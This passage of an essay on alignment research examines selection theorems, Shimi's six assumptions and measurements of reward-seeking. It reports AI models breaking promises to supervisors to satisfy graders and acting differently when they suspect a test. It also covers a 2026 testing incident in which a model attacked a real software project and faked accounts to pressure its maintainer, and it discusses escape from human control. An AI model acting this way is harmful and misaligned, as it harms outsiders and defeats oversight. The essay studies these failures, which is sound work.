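In Shimi's terms, the theorem has a criterion (competence at many goals) but no mechanism. It holds however the agent came about, so showing that training produces agents this competent requires a separate argument. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, fixed rules and no dead ends, and that the agent can observe all of it. The result depends on the variety of the goals. Shimi's warning about hidden conclusions is also relevant, because the goals in the proof are bets about frequencies, and an agent that reliably wins such bets is more or less reporting the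 frequencies.

The conclusion is about the agent's behaviour, though it sounds like a claim about its internal structure. The "world model" is information that an outsider can extract from the agent's choices, so a giant table with the right move for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

The theorem partly closes Shimi's open step, because it gives "contains a world model" an exact meaning and comes with a procedure for extracting the model. But the procedure needs a list of the environment's states and actions, and there is no obvious list for an AI agent working on the open internet. The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. It can show what a system must know to do as we ask, but not what the system would pursue if it stopped doing so, which is the question that worries alignment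 researchers most.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later weakened some of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For random agents, the allowed failure rate must be below one half. In the door example, exactly one of the two bets comes true, so an agent that tossed a coin between the buttons would win half the time without knowing anything about the key.

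Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most k times in n tries" covers a huge number of sequences of successes and failures, but a version of the theorem works with goals that combine only two. Shimi recommended this kind of simplification, since a theorem that requires less of the agent is easier to apply.

### Selection in real training

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward, starts with measurement. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common in a model. Teun van der Weij and colleagues hope that measurements will give people a common basis for testing the verbal arguments that dominate the subject. Apollo does not propose a comparison with Shimi's scheme, but the framework can be interpreted as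 matching it well. The mechanism is the training, the environments are the training tasks, and the condition on the agent is a change in how often it shows the trait.

The *Price equation*, which evolutionary biologists use to track inherited traits, shows how such an account works. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. Flattering answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and the others receive 0.4, and training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.1. Dividing it by the average reward of 0.6 gives the increase in the share of flattering answers, which is about 17 percentage points, bringing the share to 67%. This can happen even if nobody rewards flattery itself, as long as the better answers also tend to flatter.

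*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first presents a simulation in which traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became less common. It then applies the equation to small language models. Some of the traits it tracks are patterns in a model's internal activity, so it comes closer to describing structure than a coherence theorem does. But someone has to choose the trait and measure the covariance before using the equation. The equation explains a change in a particular training run, but it does not prove what every successful agent must be like.

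Forecasts need a further assumption about which traits are rewarded in which environments. Apollo Research predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking gains in every environment while a narrower trick gains in only one, so with enough variety reward-seeking wins even if it is very rare at first. As in Shimi's analysis, variety removes agents that would have done well enough in a narrower world.

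The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's model o3 that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and found that versions with more reinforcement learning more often did what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. This was one course project on one model, whose training may have been too short or too uniform, so it hardly refutes the general argument. But it does show why Shimi wanted people to check that the selection in a theorem matches the selection that takes place.

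### Is expected utility a testable theory?

In November 2021 the Alignment Forum published a conversation between Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky treated expected utility as a deep theory, one that reveals something about any sufficiently capable mind, and Ngo asked what it had successfully predicted. In the comments Wentworth sided with Yudkowsky, saying that some theories extend to new cases far better than others and that people can learn to recognise them. Another commenter, dxu, asked him for an example of a nontrivial prediction.

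Wentworth chose bacteria, many of which can turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, which is useful when the supply varies. Doing both at once would waste energy, as the circular trader wastes money, so he predicted that a bacterium will suppress one of the two reactions. More generally, he predicted that biologists could assign a value to every substance in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less. For stores such as fat, the value should be a weighted average of what the store would be worth in the futures the organism might face. Wentworth knew of no experiments on this, so he offered these as advance predictions.

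He expected exceptions, such as cells burning energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly. But he said that when a prediction fails, biologists will probably find that the organism is spending the resource on something useful that they hadn't understood.

To Shimi this sounded as if no result could count against the theory, and he wanted to know which part of it could fail. Wentworth replied that the fallback was itself a prediction, and that if biologists investigated an anomaly and found nothing behind it, that would be strong evidence against expected utility theory. Shimi accepted this as a good explanation of why some failures aren't worrying at first. Wentworth's answer is fair only if people decide beforehand what counts as useful, because an inventive biologist can think of a use for almost anything. One test would be to disable the wasteful cycle and see whether the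 bacteria do worse in the conditions they evolved in.

Yudkowsky and Wentworth seemed able to see at a glance that an alignment proposal would fail, much as complexity theorists use barriers to dismiss a hopeless proof. Shimi's larger request was that they make explicit how they did this, so that others could learn and test the method, though he granted that this might be very hard. He also read Ngo as asking which ways of thinking Yudkowsky relied on and why anyone should expect them to lead to the truth. He thought Yudkowsky had mistaken this question for a demand for modesty.

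Another commenter compared expected utility with thermodynamics. If an engine seems to beat the theoretical limit on efficiency, physicists keep the theory and look for a hidden energy source. Shimi answered that a theory can be true and still not suit the problem. Addition is never wrong, but it doesn't help with operations whose order matters. Likewise, evolution may be the wrong theory for AI given how people build it, so anyone who applies a theory to a new field has to justify doing so. He later made this a general principle in *no one size fit all epistemic strategy*.

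dxu thought this let critics off too lightly. Thermodynamics follows from more basic facts about physics, and someone who understands the connection can hardly imagine it being false. A critic should therefore pick out a particular feature of the theory, show that AGI differs in that respect, and explain why the difference undermines the conclusion. General complaints about missing predictions looked to dxu like a shortcut. Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. By that standard people would also have to accept deep theories linking AGI to capitalism, to symbolic logic or to ethics until somebody refuted each one. He was happy to call all of these useful lenses, but Yudkowsky's argument needed expected utility to be much more than that.

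Ngo is right about the burden of proof, and Shimi's own analysis of selection theorems explains why. Given its assumptions, a coherence theorem is as certain as anything in thermodynamics. But trained systems may not meet those assumptions, and the person applying the theorem has to show that they do. Critics can also meet dxu's demand, because the objections about memory and money each identify a specific difference that blocks the conclusion.

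### Does explicit epistemology help?

Ngo's second objection, this one to Shimi, was that agreeing on principles of knowledge before doing the research has a very poor record. He said that philosophers of science had done little to improve science, and that Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think had not made its readers much better at reasoning about particular problems. He also asked why, if epistemology were so useful, epistemologists weren't making breakthroughs in other fields. In his view, researchers make progress by struggling with many concrete problems until they develop good intuitions. Alignment researchers get few signals that they are on the right track, so Ngo regarded Yudkowsky's verdicts on particular proposals as valuable training data.

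Shimi replied that he wanted Yudkowsky to explain how he had done his concrete work and built up his intuitions, and wasn't asking outsiders to instruct the field. Yudkowsky had said he could write such an account, and Shimi thought it would help others judge the intuitions. He said the right comparison was with working scientists who think about method for practical reasons. He believed such thinking had helped start the scientific revolution and had remained common until the early twentieth century, and he invited Ngo to correct his history.

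This answers the question about epistemologists, but Shimi's historical claim needs more support. Successful scientists did write about method, but presumably many unsuccessful ones did too. His case is stronger when it rests on the lack of feedback that Ngo himself described. People can learn from examples without an explanation if they find out which examples were right. If nobody can yet check Yudkowsky's verdicts, a student who learns to reproduce them may be learning his mistakes.

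Selection theorems offer a small test of whether writing out a strategy speeds up research. Wentworth praised Shimi's analysis and saw its list of possible attacks as a set of experiments to run. But a reviewer revisiting Wentworth's proposal a couple of years later had seen little work on such theorems, and wondered whether they were too hard for the field at that stage. When Richens and colleagues published theirs in 2025, they cited Wentworth's discussion of what the good regulator theorem fails to prove. That discussion is explicit criticism of a method by a working researcher, as Shimi wanted, and it came from close work on a single theorem, as Ngo would have expected.

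## Six assumptions Shimi says alignment researchers must watch

Shimi's earlier analyses each examined a single argument. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), which he wrote at Conjecture, examines six assumptions that scientists and engineers in most fields can safely make. He worried that alignment researchers were making them without noticing.

*Epistemological vigilance* is the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts, models and experiments. The French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard coined the term, and the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron took it up in *Le métier de sociologue*. A survey of randomly chosen people looks objective, but random sampling discards the information about who knows whom, so it suits only questions whose answers don't depend on the details of that network. A researcher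 might also ask children to sort their games into three categories that the researcher chose, then treat the result as proof that the categories are real.

Shimi thinks each of the six assumptions also fails in some other field, and that alignment is unusual because all six are in doubt at once. The main reason is *strong optimization*, which means steering the world hard enough to bring about outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely.

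### The assumptions

*Boundedness* means that the pressures on a design have limits that people can estimate. Bridge engineers rely on it when they calculate the heaviest load a bridge will carry. Cryptographers rely on it too, usually by assuming that an attacker can run only polynomial-time computations. Shimi says that no commonly used cryptographic tool would survive an attacker without such limits. The one-time pad, an older method, would survive, but it needs a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused. This supports his broader point that removing a bound changes which designs are possible. Nobody knows how strongly a future AI system could optimize, and the only certain limits are the laws of physics, which are too loose to help.

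Researchers can respond by finding a solution that needs no bound, finding a realistic bound, or enforcing one. Theorists of distributed computing, Shimi's own field, often take the first approach and design for networks where a message may take any length of time to arrive. Shimi objects to people assuming a bound only because it lets them prove something. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, prefers a realistic bound. He argues that an AI's values need to withstand only the optimization that the AI will actually apply to them. He also says that an AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour puts less strain on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. A realistic bound gives developers a more manageable target, but they would have to estimate it again for each more capable model.

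*Direct access* means researchers can experiment on the thing they study, as people who study fluids or brains can. Geologists and archaeologists often can't, because the events they study are over. In 2022 Shimi thought alignment researchers couldn't either, because no system yet optimized the world strongly enough to be a concern.

*Iteration* means that people can try, fail and try again safely. Shimi's example is the Apollo programme. Rocket engines vibrated badly or blew up, and metal sheets warped in simulated space temperatures, so engineers tested everything and kept fixing it until it stopped breaking. A powerful AI system that optimizes for the wrong thing might leave nobody able to try again. People who work to prevent nuclear war have the same problem.

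*Relaxed ergodicity* is the assumption that averaging over the ways a system could behave now gives a good forecast of how it will behave later. This works for gas molecules in a box but fails when something selects improbable outcomes on purpose. For example, if visitors to a safe with a six-digit code each enter one code at random, each has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. The average predicts well that the safe will stay shut, until somebody works out the code. Shimi compares this failure to financial markets, where a single extreme event can matter more than everything before it. He regards convergent subgoals as a rough prediction of where strong optimization will push the world.

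*Closedness* is the assumption that researchers can study something in isolation or in a simplified environment. Physicists make this assumption all the time, but it can fail badly in computer security. For example, an attacker may recover the key to a cipher that is secure on paper by measuring how much power the processor uses. A strong optimizer would likewise look for whatever the model of its environment left out. Shimi thought that theorists had taken this problem seriously and that applied machine learning researchers mostly had not.

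Shimi calls the last assumption *Newtonian*. Someone who knows the forces on an object can calculate where it will go, and structural engineers rely on this kind of prediction. Cancer researchers can't always rely on it, because when a drug blocks some of a tumour's signalling pathways, the tumour may use the others. Similarly, an AI system under pressure to stop some behaviour might learn to hide it.

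When one assumption fails, it can make another failure worse. Without a bound on the damage, nobody can be sure of surviving a failed attempt, so iteration becomes unsafe. Researchers then can't wait for powerful systems and study them directly. A system that exploits its surroundings and works around interventions also has more ways to reach improbable outcomes, which makes averages over present behaviour less useful. But a bound that developers could enforce would make some iteration safe again.

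### Shimi's request and Conjecture's answer

Shimi asks readers to debate the six assumptions rather than reject them, and he would like to hear arguments that any of them holds. An appendix gives Conjecture's much stronger position. The company expected all six to fail by default, so researchers would have to solve alignment without them or find a way to enforce some version of them. Readers can easily mistake this position for Shimi's request, because the post gives many reasons to expect the assumptions to fail and hardly any to expect one to hold.

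One reader at first took the assumptions for Shimi's own beliefs, because he introduces them as "my current list". The reader suggested naming the problems instead, with terms such as "unboundedness" and "lack of direct access". Those names would be clearer, but they would also assume Conjecture's answer, so anyone who wanted to argue that iteration is safe would first have to reject the terms.

Shimi said "Newtonian" was the name he liked least. Robert Kirk, commenting on the post, asked whether he meant that the world might be so complex that nobody can predict the effects of an intervention, or that a strong optimizer might find another path whenever people block one. Shimi replied that both concern the same assumption, that people can predict the result of an intervention without understanding the mechanism in detail. Kirk then suggested the name "predictable dynamics".

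Kirk's original distinction between systems that are hard to predict and systems that counteract interventions is worth keeping. The weather is hard to predict, but it doesn't respond to umbrellas. A thermostat counteracts interventions, which makes it easy to predict. If someone opens a window, the heating comes on and the room stays at about 20 degrees. More data and better simulations help with the weather, but with an optimizer, researchers need to know what it is optimizing for.

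Another reader doubted that strong optimization would be new, since engineers have already optimized much of the world and a superintelligence might not be able to do much that people can't. Someone replied that speed is enough to cause the danger. If an AI system could work out within a year or two what people would need a century to invent and defend against, it wouldn't matter that people would eventually have invented it too. This is a good reply, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took AI agents days instead of years, makes it more plausible. But a proof needs only computation, while a new weapon or factory also needs materials and physical tests, which are harder to speed up.

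### What experimenters can reach now

Direct access is the assumption that has changed most since 2022. Capable AI agents now exist, and researchers can copy them, retrain them and rerun them under slightly different conditions. Researchers still lack direct access to agents more capable than these.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this access in the o3 experiment mentioned earlier. A model that seeks reward and a model that pursues what its developers intend act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership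 prefers finishing the task. They trained the beliefs in, rather than stating them in the model's instructions, because a model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued. The method also detected a tendency that had been trained in deliberately. An open model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

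In 2021 researchers could debate whether training would produce such a motive, but they had no comparable way to measure it. The measurement has limits. The early version broke fewer promises than before under both beliefs, so the documents themselves seem to have made honesty more prominent. Some models also recognised tests of this kind. One decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that, so counting its choices alone would have made reward-seeking look like loyalty to users.

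### An incident and its replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could hack. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

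The closedness assumption failed here. The target was inside a simulated network, but the model looked for a way in through a stranger's software.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulated internet. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. Adding an explicit order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

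Anyone making the Newtonian assumption would have expected that evidence which changed the model's judgement would also change its actions. The researchers suspect the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For instance, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers also use such files.

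They then ran eight models through 100 varied, simulated scenarios in which an attack on an outsider might help with a hacking task.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
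| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

The OpenAI models show how a result can fail to carry over to later models. Someone who tested only GPT-5.5 would have seen no attempts, and might have expected none from its successors. The model's written reasoning would have given some warning, because when GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles that a more capable model might overcome. This assumes that the reasoning reflected what drove the model, which Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot verify.

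Among the Anthropic models, those newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. This is a practical case of Shimi's worry about Newtonian thinking, because developers change the training and the test results improve, but two very different mechanisms could explain the improvement. The suspicion doesn't prove that the newer models are hiding anything, since a more capable model could both have better aims and be better at spotting artificial details.

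Models can also misbehave *more* in a test if they think nothing in it is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do outside the test. But Mythos 5 described real people as simulated during the original incident. AISI's researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the scenario is fake. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can be wrong about that. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

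### Is there a second try?

AISI did get a second try after July. It tightened its security and monitoring, investigated the failure and tested newer models for the same behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, expects this to continue. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

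Carlsmith makes a more detailed case for learning from experiments, but he accepts that developers can't test whether an AI system would refuse a real chance to escape human control for good, because a failure would be catastrophic. He calls situations that offer this chance dangerous. Developers have to train and test in safe situations and hope that the good behaviour carries over.

He thinks it sometimes will. Imagine an AI that can press a button for extra computing power, which would help with almost any task. Its developers train it never to press the button, but they can't test it with fans of one particular football team. They can train it with fans of some other teams, then check that it still leaves the button alone with fans of teams it hasn't met. If that works repeatedly, they have good reason to expect it to work with the team they can't test. Developers can run such checks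 on AI systems at enormous scale and computer speed, which psychologists can't do with people.

Each generation of systems also only has to be safe enough to help people prepare the next, so a single system's values don't have to survive a leap from human-level ability to vast superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that developers should avoid increasing a system's abilities at the same time as they first give it dangerous options, because new abilities may change how it thinks in ways that are harder to predict.

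All this depends on the AI following instructions in safe situations and not faking that behavior. Carlsmith is very worried about faking. Even if the AI meets both conditions, he thinks the dangerous situations may differ from every safe one in some way that matters, such as giving the AI real power rather than a small amount.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, think this difference is decisive. Their online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI systems into those that come before the point where a failure would be fatal and those that come after. Lessons from the earlier systems apply to the later ones only through a theory of how AI minds change between the two, and nobody can test that theory in advance. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* compares this to making a man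 mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse power over a country. His restraint while the townspeople can still throw him out reveals little about what he would do with an army. The problem remains even if progress is gradual, because a series of small steps must still at some point reach the stage where a failure would be fatal.

The same essay points out that physicists had tested Newton's mechanics in many ways before they found that it breaks down at very high speeds. The main warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. This example supports both sides, because observations within the familiar range did reveal that something was wrong, but astronomers at first blamed an undiscovered planet.

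Space probes are another comparison, since engineers can send a probe new software after launch but can't physically repair it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that even extreme preparation only sometimes succeeds under such conditions. A commenter there quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of blurring the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures.

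Christiano is right that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. The moon landing illustrates the difference. Shimi cites Apollo as a triumph of iteration, while Carlsmith cites the landing as a complex feat that worked on the first try that mattered. Both are right, because engineers tested the parts repeatedly and then flew a mission that nobody had flown before. But they could also use well-tested physics to predict how an engine that worked on the ground would perform in space. Shimi had told Holtman that alignment lacks this kind of science.

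The strongest argument for caution therefore holds even if experiments on present models are useful, as long as predictions from one model to the next are still unreliable. The jump from 0% to 32% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that they are. Developers could measure this reliability by publishing a forecast of each new model's behaviour before they test it. That record could not include the first dangerous system, but developers who kept making wrong forecasts about harmless models would have little reason to trust their forecast for a dangerous one.
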